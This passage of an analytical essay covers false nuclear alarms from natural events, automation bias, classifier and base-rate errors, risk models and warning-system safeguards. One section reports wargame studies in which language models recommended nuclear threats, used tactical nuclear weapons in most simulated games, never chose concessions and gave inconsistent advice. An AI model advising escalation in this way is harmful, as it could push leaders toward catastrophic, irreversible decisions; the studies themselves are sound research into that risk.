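Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, whether that source was a human or an AI. Trusting a well-tested source more is usually sensible, but the tests may not have included the natural event that the system now misclassifies.

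The study concludes that the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, was much more common. In the cadets' easier trials with AI advice, it counts 44 percent as rejections of correct advice and 4 percent as acceptance of wrong advice. This comparison is less convincing because the study apparently included almost all such trials (it analysed 516, and the experiment's design implies about 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Many of the "rejections" must then have been cases in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed.

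An experiment on military targeting provides better evidence of distrust. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its abstract, which reports strong aversion to algorithms, especially when an attack could cause a lot of collateral damage. If the same is true of nuclear warning, crews might be most sceptical when a mistake would do the most harm. In the experiment, explanations of the AI's advice reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

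Scepticism about a computer's output can also be deadly. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake by accepting a wrong identification.

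The West Point results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, although the experiment could not prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were also looking at pictures for a little course credit. A warning crew works as a team and has several sources of information, but may be frightened and short of time. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that when information arrives quickly, leaders tend to assume the machine has already checked it.

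### Why rare natural events are hard for machine learning

A classifier learns from examples, but few exist of the natural events most likely to cause a serious alarm. Satellites recorded only 14 objects wider than about 7.5 metres hitting the atmosphere between 1994 and 2024. Smaller fireballs are common, but many are much briefer, so they are an imperfect substitute.

There are no recorded examples of the kind of attack the system must detect. Missile tests provide data on rocket plumes, but not on hundreds of missiles launched together. No state has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, so today's satellites have presumably never recorded a nuclear flash. Developers would have to rely on old recordings and simulations.

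Training a classifier on simulated attacks could make it more likely to mistake test data for a real attack. The test data on NORAD's screens in 1979 would have matched its training examples, so it might have rated an attack as even more likely than the officers did.

Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Podvig notes that institutions can learn only so much from nuclear incidents because there is no systematic record of them. The missing record would also limit a machine's training data.

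A classifier can also be very confident about a signal unlike anything in its training data. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that AI systems can produce unpredictable outputs in such situations and could make false alarms in early warning more likely. Part of the reason is mathematical. Many classifiers give each category a score, s, and convert the scores into probabilities:

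Probability of category i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ sum of e^(s) over all categories

Suppose the only categories are nuclear explosion, lightning and reflected sunlight, and an asteroid's flash scores 4, 1 and 0. The probability of a nuclear explosion is then:

e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 58.3 ≈ 94%

The invented scores mean only that a nuclear explosion is the best match among the classifier's three categories. The classifier has no "asteroid" category, so it has to divide the full 100 percent probability among those three.

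Even a classifier with the right categories can exaggerate the chance of an attack if its training data contains too many attacks. Suppose half of its examples are simulated attacks, and it then gives a new signal a 99 percent chance of being one. If its estimates are accurate for the training data, the signal is 99 times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless event. But if harmless events that set off the system are really 100,000 times as common as attacks, the odds of an attack are:

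99 × 1/100,000 ≈ 0.001

The chance of an attack is therefore about 0.1 percent, not 99 percent. Petrov made a rough version of this correction when he considered how unlikely a surprise attack was. Engineers can build the correction into a program, but someone has to choose a figure for how likely an attack is before any alarm, and the right figure would change during a crisis.

### Unfamiliar signals and the option to abstain

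One remedy is to let the classifier report an unknown event instead of choosing the nearest category. Engineers can measure how far a signal lies from the training examples and set a limit beyond which the classifier does not assign a category. They can also train several classifiers separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the signal is unfamiliar.

Both methods work best when the unfamiliar signal looks very different from the familiar ones. An asteroid is harder to recognise because its flash and blast partly resemble those of a weapon, and several classifiers trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. No published results appear to show how often either method would catch an asteroid in early-warning data.

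A real attack might also count as unfamiliar, since the training data contains none. A strict limit on unfamiliarity would then make the program abstain during an attack, while a loose one could let it mistake natural events for attacks. If the system only advises, a crew can look for other evidence when the result is uncertain.

No human reviews an autonomous system's decision to launch, so its designers must decide in advance what it does when its classifier cannot identify an explosion. If the system holds fire, an enemy might prevent retaliation by making an attack look unusual. If it treats the explosion as an attack, an unusual natural event could trigger a launch.

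### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders might also consult language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, about how to respond to a warning. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the people making the decision. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), found that most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. Newer studies have had more mixed results.

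*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, but the rate for nuclear threats ranged from 8 to 22 percent across models.

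The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each model each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked such a model only once would not know whether it would give different advice if asked again.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found much more nuclear use in a longer simulation. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

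GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. The result still matters for early warning, where decisions always have a deadline.

The rules of a simulated crisis can matter as much as the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war when they could set their own goals, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons when the researchers told the side with extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and could not separate the effect of this instruction from other differences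 between their game and Payne's.

None of these studies tests whether a model would recognise a natural event. They give the model a written account of a crisis, not sensor readings that might come from an asteroid. The closest comparison is Payne's games, which occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one. Only the affected player knew this was an accident. The opponent had to judge whether a real escalation was deliberate, whereas in a natural false alarm the other side has done nothing.

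Jensen and colleagues' benchmark also did not let models ask for more information, as a sensible crew would after an unexplained flash. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. A fixed list of options may hide some of the caution that a model would show in practice.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames with language models can expose failures but cannot establish that a model is safe to use in a real crisis. That is a fair reading of these results. They are a good reason not to let the tested models decide on retaliation, but they provide little evidence about whether a specialised classifier could tell a fireball from a bomb.

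### The case for AI as a checker

Within about a second, a program with suitable sensors could measure how quickly a flash brightened and check whether its source was moving. A crew would take much longer. The program would also work just as well in the middle of the night, when the American alarm of 3 June 1980 began.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues more broadly that AI can process huge amounts of data quickly and might therefore reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that better early warning could partly offset the ways AI makes conflicts more dangerous. Neither claim is based on measurements of a working system.

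The argument is fairly strong for fireballs because the program would not have to learn everything from examples. Engineers can calculate how quickly a nuclear flash should brighten and how fast an asteroid should move, and write explicit tests for both. Sensor quality would still matter, and the software that finds fireballs in weather-satellite data missed about a quarter of the known ones.

The safest role for such a program would be to check warnings that another system had already raised. If it could not issue warnings itself, it would not add false alarms. If it correctly identified a hypothetical 90 percent of the fireballs that the main system had reported as explosions, it would reduce those false reports by a factor of ten. However, it might fail on the same events as the main system if both used the same sensor.

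The main risk is that a checker might dismiss a real explosion as a fireball, so crews would need to see its evidence as well as its conclusion. For example, it could report that the source of the light had moved 19 kilometres in one second, which an officer could compare with data from another satellite. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that designs encouraging people to verify a machine's output are among the most effective ways to reduce automation bias.

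Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. A short report of the two or three measurements that best distinguish a fireball from a bomb would be more useful than a long analysis that leaders would not have time to read.

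## How likely is retaliation against a natural event?

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely retaliation is. Scientists have measured how often large asteroids explode in the atmosphere, but they can only guess how likely a military is to mistake an explosion for a bomb and then fire. Different guesses give estimates from once in several hundred years to once in billions of years. These estimates are still useful because they show which guesses change the result most.

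### Multiplying five numbers

For an asteroid, the estimate is a product:

Mistaken strikes a year = suitable explosions a year × share over the relevant territory × chance of misidentification × chance that later checks fail × chance that the system acts

An asteroid explodes with an energy of at least 5 kilotons about once a year somewhere in the world. Russia covers about 3.4 percent of the Earth's surface, so an explosion of that size should occur over Russia about once in 29 years. The table assumes that smaller explosions would not be mistaken for a nuclear weapon, and combines this rate with three sets of guesses.

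| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions of at least 5 kilotons a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | Measured rate, assumed threshold |
| Share over Russia | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 | Measured |
| Chance of misidentification | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Chance that later checks fail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Chance that the system acts | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | Assumed |
| Average wait for a mistaken strike | 3 billion years | 3 million years | 600 years | Calculated |

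The high column describes a machine that is always switched on, has poor sensors and fires after any explosion that gets past its checks. The middle column could describe one that leaders switch on only 1 percent of the time. No public evidence shows that any state has such a machine, so these are estimates of what could follow if one built it. The columns differ by a factor of about five million, entirely because of the assumed numbers.

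The result also depends on the threshold, the territory and the period considered. Lowering the threshold to 1 kiloton would roughly triple the rate. If the machine responded only to explosions within 100 kilometres of Moscow, the relevant share of the Earth's surface would fall from 3.4 percent to about 0.006 percent, and the 600 years in the high column would become more than 300,000. The chance of a 5-kiloton asteroid explosion anywhere over Russia during a single 30-day crisis is only about 0.3 percent.

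India and Pakistan together cover about 0.8 percent of the Earth's surface, so they should expect such an explosion about once every 120 years. But the chance of misidentification there may have been well above 10 percent in 2002, since, according to Worden, the two countries lacked suitable sensors. SpaceNews reported that the US Defense Department was working to share its data on asteroid strikes with countries that might be under missile attack, but that sharing the data took several weeks.

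For the Moon and sunlit clouds, the historical record is a better guide than this calculation, because those alarms depended on where the sensors were pointing. The Moon set off a false alarm in an American system in 1960, and sunlight set one off in a Soviet system in 1983, which is one alarm per country in about 65 years. Engineers corrected both faults, so the rate may now be lower, unless new equipment has introduced new faults.

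### How believable is an alarm?

The chance that an alarm is real depends on the base rate of attacks, meaning how often they happen before anyone considers a particular alarm. Suppose a country expects one real attack per 1,000 years, its system detects 99 percent of attacks, and natural events cause one false alarm per 100 years. All three numbers are assumed. Over 100,000 years, the system would detect 99 real attacks and raise 1,000 false alarms, so the chance that any one alarm is real is:

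99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to 10 percent a year. The same calculation gives:

(0.1 × 0.99) ÷ (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

The sensors and the rate of natural false alarms have not changed. Leaders would be right to take the alarm more seriously in the crisis, but if they fired immediately, they would still have a 9 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

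| Real attacks expected a year | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |

The last row shows the result if the crisis also makes false alarms ten times as common, for example because crews pass on signals they would normally dismiss. A crisis might raise the chance of misreading an asteroid, even though it does not make asteroids more frequent.

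Leaders may not reason this way under pressure. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) describes a 1995 study in which Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck warned that a president who ignored the base rate might overestimate the chance that an alarm was real. They thought the end of the Cold War had made this mistake more likely, since attacks had probably become rarer relative to false alarms.

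### When one event fools two checks

If two checks each fail once in 100 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. The general rule is:

Chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails, given that the first has failed

If whatever fools the first check always fools the second, the last term is 1 and both fail once in 100 cases. This is a common-cause error, and even a weak link between the checks makes it much more likely that both will fail. If only one in ten of the first check's failures has a cause that also defeats the second, both fail about once in 900 cases.

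How likely an asteroid is to trigger retaliation depends on which checks a system combines. Light and seismic sensors could both respond to the same airburst, but a gamma-ray detector would not.

Communications can fail together in the same way. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes how Strategic Air Command lost contact with the Thule radar on 24 November 1961. When officers tried to call NORAD, that line was dead too. The two simultaneous failures looked like the start of an attack, and bomber crews prepared to take off. A single switch had failed at a telephone relay tower in Colorado, and the telephone company had not built the separate circuits it was supposed to. The alert ended after an American bomber over Greenland made contact with the radar station.

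A power cut in 1965 produced an even closer match to the conditions that might set off an automatic launch. When electricity failed across the north-eastern United States, a display at the Office of Emergency Planning showed 22 yellow lights, meaning it had lost contact with bomb sensors. Faulty circuits in the display also turned on two red lights, which indicated nuclear explosions near Salt Lake City and Charlotte. One blackout would have satisfied a rule that required both an explosion signal and a loss of contact.

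A crisis can be a common cause of failure in several checks. As the Cuban Missile Crisis was ending on 28 October 1962, operators at a New Jersey radar warned that a missile was about to hit Florida. A satellite had come into view while they were running a test tape of a simulated attack. The facility that should have told them about the satellite was busy with other work because of the crisis, and the radars that could have checked the report were not operating. Multiplying the peacetime failure rates of those checks would have greatly underestimated the chance of this combination.

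### How often American sensors raised an alarm

The most detailed public counts of American alarms cover 1977 to 1983. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reproduces NORAD's figures for three kinds of conference call between command posts.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
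|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The routine missile display conferences were responses to real launches, not false alarms. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, the Pentagon's command centre started one whenever sensors detected a launch, and foreign launches regularly prompted them.

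The next column gives the number of conferences in which duty officers had to decide whether an ambiguous signal was a threat. That number rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so it does not show that the system was becoming less reliable.

A threat assessment conference was much more serious. It brought in senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they could order bomber crews to prepare for take-off. The highest level was a missile attack conference, which would have included the president, but by 1985 nobody had called one.

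There were 999 threat evaluations but only 6 of the higher-level threat assessment conferences, so crews resolved nearly all doubtful signals early. Some of the 999 may have had natural causes, but the figures do not separate these from other causes. Marsh gives a solar reflection as an example of a cause that would end the process at this stage.

None of the four conferences in 1979 and 1980 had a natural cause. A falling rocket body detected by the Mount Hebo radar led to one of them, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. NORAD's test data, the Soviet training missiles and the failed chip led to the others. Marsh's claim that the sensor site never had any sign of a launch is true of the test data and the chip, but in the other two cases sensors had detected real objects.

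These counts also change the base-rate calculation. Serious false alarms of all kinds were about 100 times as common as the calculation assumed natural ones to be. With one false alarm a year, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 9 percent to 0.1 percent in peacetime, and from 91 percent to 9 percent in the crisis.

### Marsh's estimate for two simultaneous alarms

Marsh used the figures to compare two launch policies. Under the first, the president might fire on a report from one kind of sensor, and a false alarm would create an opportunity for a mistaken launch about once a year. Under the stricter policy, which Marsh calls launch under attack, the president would still fire before any warhead exploded, but only if satellites and radar both reported an attack. A mistaken launch would then require two false alarms to overlap.

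A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Marsh allowed 3 minutes to carry out a launch order. The second false alarm would therefore have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. With one false alarm a year, the chance of this is:

27 ÷ (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.00005

This works out at about once in 19,500 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is 9 minutes and the rate is about once in 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that under this policy the United States "will probably never accidentally launch a retaliatory strike".

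That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation assumes that the two alarms are independent. If one in every 100 false alarms instead came from an event that set off both the satellite and radar alarms, a double false alarm would occur about once a century, almost 200 times as often as Marsh estimated.

### A model of mistaken retaliation

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fuller model of a mistaken strike between the United States and Russia. The model is a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. They gave each uncertain input a range of values and ran the model 10,000 times with different combinations of those values.

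| Input | Assumed value | Source of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | Most likely 2% a year, at most 6% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | Marsh's figures |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | Marsh's figures |

Barrett and his co-authors ran two versions, one in which leaders might respond to a false alarm at any time and one in which they would believe an alarm only during a crisis.

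| Yearly chance of a mistaken strike | Leaders might fire at any time | Leaders would fire only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

These figures cover all the usual kinds of false alarm plus nuclear terrorism, so the share from natural events must be smaller. The model has no separate category for natural events. Sunlight and weather belong to the "usual" false alarms, but an asteroid is more like a terrorist attack because the explosion is real. In the version of the model where leaders might launch at any time, Barrett and colleagues estimated that the usual causes would produce an alarm serious enough for a launch decision about once in 100 years, and terrorism about once in 1,700 years.

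The model also includes the time crews need to resolve an alarm. If the average is y minutes and leaders must decide within w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is:

P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

With an assumed average of 3 minutes, the formula gives about 5 percent for a 9-minute deadline and 37 percent for a 3-minute deadline. It suits problems that crews can usually settle by telephoning the radar station. It would be badly wrong for an event like the Pacific explosion of 1990, which took months to identify.

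### Where asteroids fit

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett's model covers 14 routes to nuclear war. One of these begins with a "nonmilitary event" that looks like an attack, which is where most natural triggers belong. The basic equation is:

Nuclear wars a year = (real threats a year × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs of attack a year × chance that one leads to a strike)

Baum and colleagues did not put numbers into their model because they thought doing so would require too much guesswork. Instead, they listed 60 incidents that might have led towards nuclear war. Fifteen were false alarms, and three of those had natural causes: the Moon in 1960, the solar storm in 1967 and sunlight in 1983. Three out of 15 is not a reliable estimate of the share of false alarms with natural causes, since they did not search equally thoroughly for every kind of incident. They also classed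 a short circuit that sent a French bomber into the air in 1966 as a nonmilitary event, although it was a technical fault.

They expect nonmilitary events to occur at about the same rate in crises as in quiet times. This is reasonable for asteroids and sunlight, but their list also includes the false report about Florida in 1962, which shows that a crisis can make a harmless object much harder to identify.

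None of the 15 false alarms involved an explosion, so the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* treats asteroids separately. It describes seven past events that could have led to a mistaken attack, ranging from the 1990 Pacific explosion to a 173-kiloton explosion over the Bering Sea in 2018. The US military assessed both as possible nuclear events. Monitoring crews are supposed to check large explosions, so these assessments do not mean that anyone believed an attack was under way.

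### The proposed one-metre boundary

Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, found that research on asteroid risk had left out the possibility that an asteroid explosion could cause a nuclear war by mistake. He proposed that policymakers treat asteroids as small as 1 metre across as a potential cause of such a war. He put the threshold for worldwide environmental damage at 100 metres.

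Baum borrowed the idea of a boundary from environmental policy, where it marks a cautious limit when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Baum is not predicting that a one-metre asteroid is likely to start a war. A stony asteroid of that size typically releases only about 0.07 kilotons.

The formula that Brown and colleagues fitted to larger explosions, when extended to smaller ones, suggests that about 20 explosions of at least this energy occur every year, including roughly two over Russia every three years. None is known to have caused an attack warning. One metre is therefore a reasonable size at which to start paying attention, but reaching that size doesn't make an asteroid likely to cause a false alarm. The danger also depends on where the asteroid explodes, who is watching and what they expect to see.

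### How far can these estimates be trusted?

Published estimates of the risk of accidental or deliberate nuclear war vary widely. Baum's review of the research describes a model from the early 1980s in which false alarms are certain to cause a nuclear war eventually, because it assumes that missiles will keep getting faster and that a country will always fire if it cannot resolve an alarm in time. The review also includes Hellman's estimate that the risk from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis is 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Lundgren used many personal estimates to calculate a 61 percent chance that nuclear war could have happened during the Cold War. Paté-Cornell and Neu described their own inputs as "deliberately arbitrary". The results differ partly because the models cover different risks, but much of the variation comes from numbers that the modelers had to invent.

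The chance that a leader would fire on a false alarm is especially hard to estimate, because it has never happened. Barrett and his co-authors began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the occasions when leaders could have fired but did not. After n such occasions, the average estimate is:

1 ÷ (n + 2)

They knew of only one false alarm that had reached this level, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. One case would give an average estimate of one in three. If Podvig is right that President Yeltsin probably never used his nuclear briefcase, there may have been no such alarm, and the estimate would rise to one in two. Evidence that a past alarm was less dangerous would make the estimated danger greater. The same method, applied to the seven asteroid explosions, would give the next one a one-in-nine chance of causing a strike, which is hard to believe when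 there is no public evidence that anyone considered firing after any of the seven.

Better data could improve some of these numbers. Barrett and colleagues relied on alarm counts that were 30 years old, and they note that NORAD has chosen not to publish false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. They also had to assume that Russian systems worked much like American ones. The US government may not have better estimates, since RAND found that the government did not appear to use any consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

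The strength of the links between failures is an even larger gap. Barrett and his co-authors assumed that their inputs were uncorrelated, apart from the connections built into the fault tree. But a single crisis could disrupt communications, tire crews and make leaders expect an attack. Outsiders cannot measure these links, and even the governments concerned may have too few examples to do so.

The absence of any mistaken strike is reassuring, but it rules out only fairly high risks. After n years without a strike, the highest yearly risk that a standard 95 percent test would accept is:

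1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, this gives an upper limit of 8 percent a year, well above Barrett and colleagues' average of 2 percent. Extending the period to 2026 lowers the limit only to about 6 percent. Even at a constant risk of 2 percent a year, the chance of no strike in those 51 years would be 36 percent. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether the risk is 2 percent a year or 0.002 percent. Baum and colleagues add that a sufficiently destructive war would have left nobody to study the record, so anyone who does study it will find no such war.

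No known false alarm has led to a launch, and people made the decision each time. This record therefore provides some evidence about how often people would launch by mistake, but almost none about how often an autonomous system would.

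## Which safeguards reduce the danger, and what does each cost?

Past alarms show which safeguards would have helped. Most add delay, which matters much more to a state that plans to launch on warning than to one that plans to absorb an attack first. Others reveal secrets or give an enemy a way to prevent retaliation.

The table lists safeguards that a state can build into its own warning system. People rejected the false alarms in the third column, but the safeguards would have caught the same mistakes without relying on someone to doubt the alarm.

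| Safeguard | Step it protects | Recorded alarm it would have caught | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual phenomenology | Judging | The Moon in 1960; sunlight in 1983 | About ten minutes' wait for radar |
| Two viewing angles | Judging | Sunlight in 1983 | More satellites |
| A sign that nature cannot produce | Judging | Possibly the Pacific explosion of 1990 | Days, if the sign is fallout |
| Separate assessment of each explosion | Judging | None known | Staff time during a large attack |
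| Two-action release | Notifying | None known | A second or so |
| Enforced delay | Deciding | NORAD's test data in 1979; sunlight in 1983 | Missiles destroyed during the wait |
| No launch on missing data | Deciding | The lost contact with Thule in 1961 | An enemy could block retaliation by cutting the data |

### Checks on the sensors

The price of dual phenomenology is the wait for the second sensor, which is at least nine minutes in Blair's timeline.

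The rule fails if the second sensor is missing. Barrett imagines a Russian satellite that reports flares near American missile fields just before orbital debris destroys it. No other satellite is in position to check the report, and the sudden loss of contact looks like sabotage. The scenario was realistic when Barrett wrote it, because in November 2015 Russia had only one working early-warning satellite.

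The two sensors also need different weaknesses. Infrared and radar are a good pair for detecting missiles, but light and ground-shock sensors are a poor pair for detecting nuclear explosions because an asteroid can produce both signals. Pairing a light sensor with a receiver for the electromagnetic pulse would exclude asteroids, although the receiver would also have to distinguish lightning from a nuclear pulse.

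A second viewing angle costs money but adds almost no delay. According to Forden and colleagues, Russia reserved positions for warning satellites on both sides of the United States. Around sunrise and sunset, the Sun shines almost straight into the satellite on one side, but the satellite on the other side can still watch the missile fields. In 2000, Russian experts estimated that a completely new system of this kind would cost $675 million. Such a system would remove false alarms from reflections but not from fireballs, which both satellites would see.

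Designers can also reduce glare within a single sensor. A satellite that detects exhaust at 4.3 micrometres picks up less reflected sunlight than one that uses 2.7, because the air absorbs more sunlight at that wavelength. But it cannot detect a missile until the missile has climbed to 30 or 40 kilometres, compared with 10 to 15 at the shorter wavelength. Polarising filters, like those in some sunglasses, might cut glare without this delay. A joint American-Russian research project could have studied them for about $250 million in total, but the United States cancelled it in March 1999.

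The most decisive safeguard would be to require the detection of fresh fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, before any retaliation. No asteroid, volcano or storm produces them, so this rule would exclude every natural trigger. But fallout usually takes days to reach a sampling station, so only a state that planned to absorb an attack before retaliating could use the rule.

Gamma rays would immediately distinguish a nuclear explosion from an asteroid, but air absorbs them, so the detectors would have to be close to the explosion and might not survive it. An electromagnetic pulse travels much further. But if a system required a pulse to confirm a nuclear explosion and its receiver had failed, it would misclassify a real one as an asteroid.

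### Checks on the message and the decision

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, SI 534-16, contains several procedural safeguards. Hayes highlights one that requires crews to assess every nuclear detonation separately, even after judging earlier missiles or explosions to be part of an attack. Without that rule, one confirmed explosion could make the next flash seem confirmed too. An asteroid that arrived during a limited nuclear war should therefore get the same scrutiny as one in peacetime.

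The rule would be hard to follow in a large attack. A crew that needed one minute to assess each explosion would take more than three hours to assess 200. Crews might also repeat the same mistake if all their assessments relied on the same faulty sensor.

The instruction also guards against accidental messages. In peacetime, an operator who sends a regional missile warning must take two actions to release it, such as pressing a button twice. One person can do both. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with a single action. That saves very little time, and it removes the check when an accidental report would be most dangerous.

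Requiring two actions for release prevents accidental presses, but it doesn't stop an operator who mistakenly believes an attack is under way. The emergency worker who sent Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 believed the attack was real and would presumably have pressed the button twice. The requirement also wouldn't have prevented NORAD's false warnings, which came from test data and a faulty chip without any operator pressing a release button.

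A unit that sends a false report must immediately send a cancellation and announce it on a voice conference. If a fault keeps producing false reports, the unit can switch off its transmissions until engineers fix the fault. A similar rule at NORAD would have stopped the faulty chip from sending more false numbers in June 1980, but it would also have blocked any real warning from the same equipment. A cancellation helps only if the recipient has not yet acted, so it would come too late for a machine that fired on the first report.

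An enforced delay would give an autonomous retaliation system time to receive word that an alarm was false. Half an hour would have been long enough for the alarms of 1979 and 1983. In Barrett and colleagues' model, a half-hour delay would leave fewer than 0.01 percent of alarms unresolved if crews took an average of 3 minutes to resolve each one. That estimate is too optimistic for an asteroid, but after half an hour the crew would at least know whether more explosions had followed.

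If the attack is real, waiting means losing some of the weapons. Podvig describes a massive Soviet programme in the 1980s that reduced this loss by hardening the forces, so that a missile could still launch after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. A delay can also fail because leaders may shorten it in a crisis, just as commanders may drop the two-action rule.

The last safeguard in the table is to do nothing by default when data are missing. Under this default, the lost contact with Thule in 1961 would not have counted as evidence of an attack. The default greatly weakens deterrence for a system like Perimeter, for which the leaders' silence is one of the conditions for launch. An enemy who knew about the default could try to prevent retaliation by cutting the communication lines.

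A partial remedy is to make harmless silences easier to recognise. Under SI 534-16, regional warning units must immediately report any change in their capability that lasts, or is expected to last, more than two minutes. They also report the cause and how long they expect the repair to take. If data lines or central computers fail, sensor crews can read out their data by voice. These measures would not help if the same event cut the voice lines.

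### Testing an automated classifier

A state that used AI to interpret warnings would need to test it on records of natural events, including fireballs, eruptions, solar storms and glare. Some of these records exist. In 2022, NASA JPL reported that its public database contained nearly a thousand fireballs dating back to 1988, and that the Space Force had agreed to release their light curves. Smith and colleagues had posted data on more than 1,700 fireballs detected by weather satellites by 2021.

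Russia may have the best recordings of glare. Its warning satellites send almost all their raw data to the ground, which by 2000 had produced what Forden and colleagues call "an enviable database of natural phenomena". The American DSP satellites filtered out most of the natural background in orbit, so those details were lost. Sharing the Russian recordings would help other countries test their systems, but it would also reveal what Russian sensors can detect.

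Developers should report error rates separately for each kind of event, because good results on thousands of small fireballs could otherwise hide failures on the few large ones. The test events must also be absent from the training data. If two satellites recorded the same fireball, for example, one recording should not be used for training and the other for testing.

A classifier that correctly identified all 14 of the large objects on Chow and Brown's list could still have a true error rate as high as 19 percent, at the standard 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 events without a mistake. Developers would have to simulate most of those events, so the result would depend on how accurate the simulations were.

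The acceptable error rate depends on what the classifier controls. Eos' *A bolide in the sky* reports that NASA's team wanted about 95 percent of its fireball detections to be correct, up from about 80 percent, before posting them with minimal human checking. One error in 20 detections may be acceptable on a public website, but not in a system that could start a nuclear war.

In 2022 a person still checked each detection before publication, according to a talk by NASA (2022). Smith and colleagues recommend that this person ignore the program's confidence score, so that it does not influence their judgement. This precaution against automation bias takes little effort and would suit a warning centre too. The score would also be hard to interpret because, as *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out, people do not normally know how an AI reaches its conclusions.

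A classifier should also be able to abstain. Trials should include events that mislead several sensors at once, because a system might pass a separate test of each sensor and still fail a combined one. Testers could simulate a repeat of the 1967 solar storm, which blinded radars and disrupted radio at the same time, or an eruption near a naval base, with lightning, ground shock and broken cables.

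Realistic test data can cause a false alarm, as it did at NORAD in 1979, so the trials need separate equipment. The trials also cover only the combinations of events that testers think of, and few people would have thought to test the chain of coincidences behind the false alarm of October 1962.

### What states can tell each other

Launch notifications help prevent radar crews from mistaking a test or research rocket for an attack. They require little beyond revealing the launch in advance, but they must reach the people watching the radar, and Norway's notice in 1995 probably did not. An attacker could also announce a test to disguise the first missile of a real attack, so crews would still need to check the path of any announced launch.

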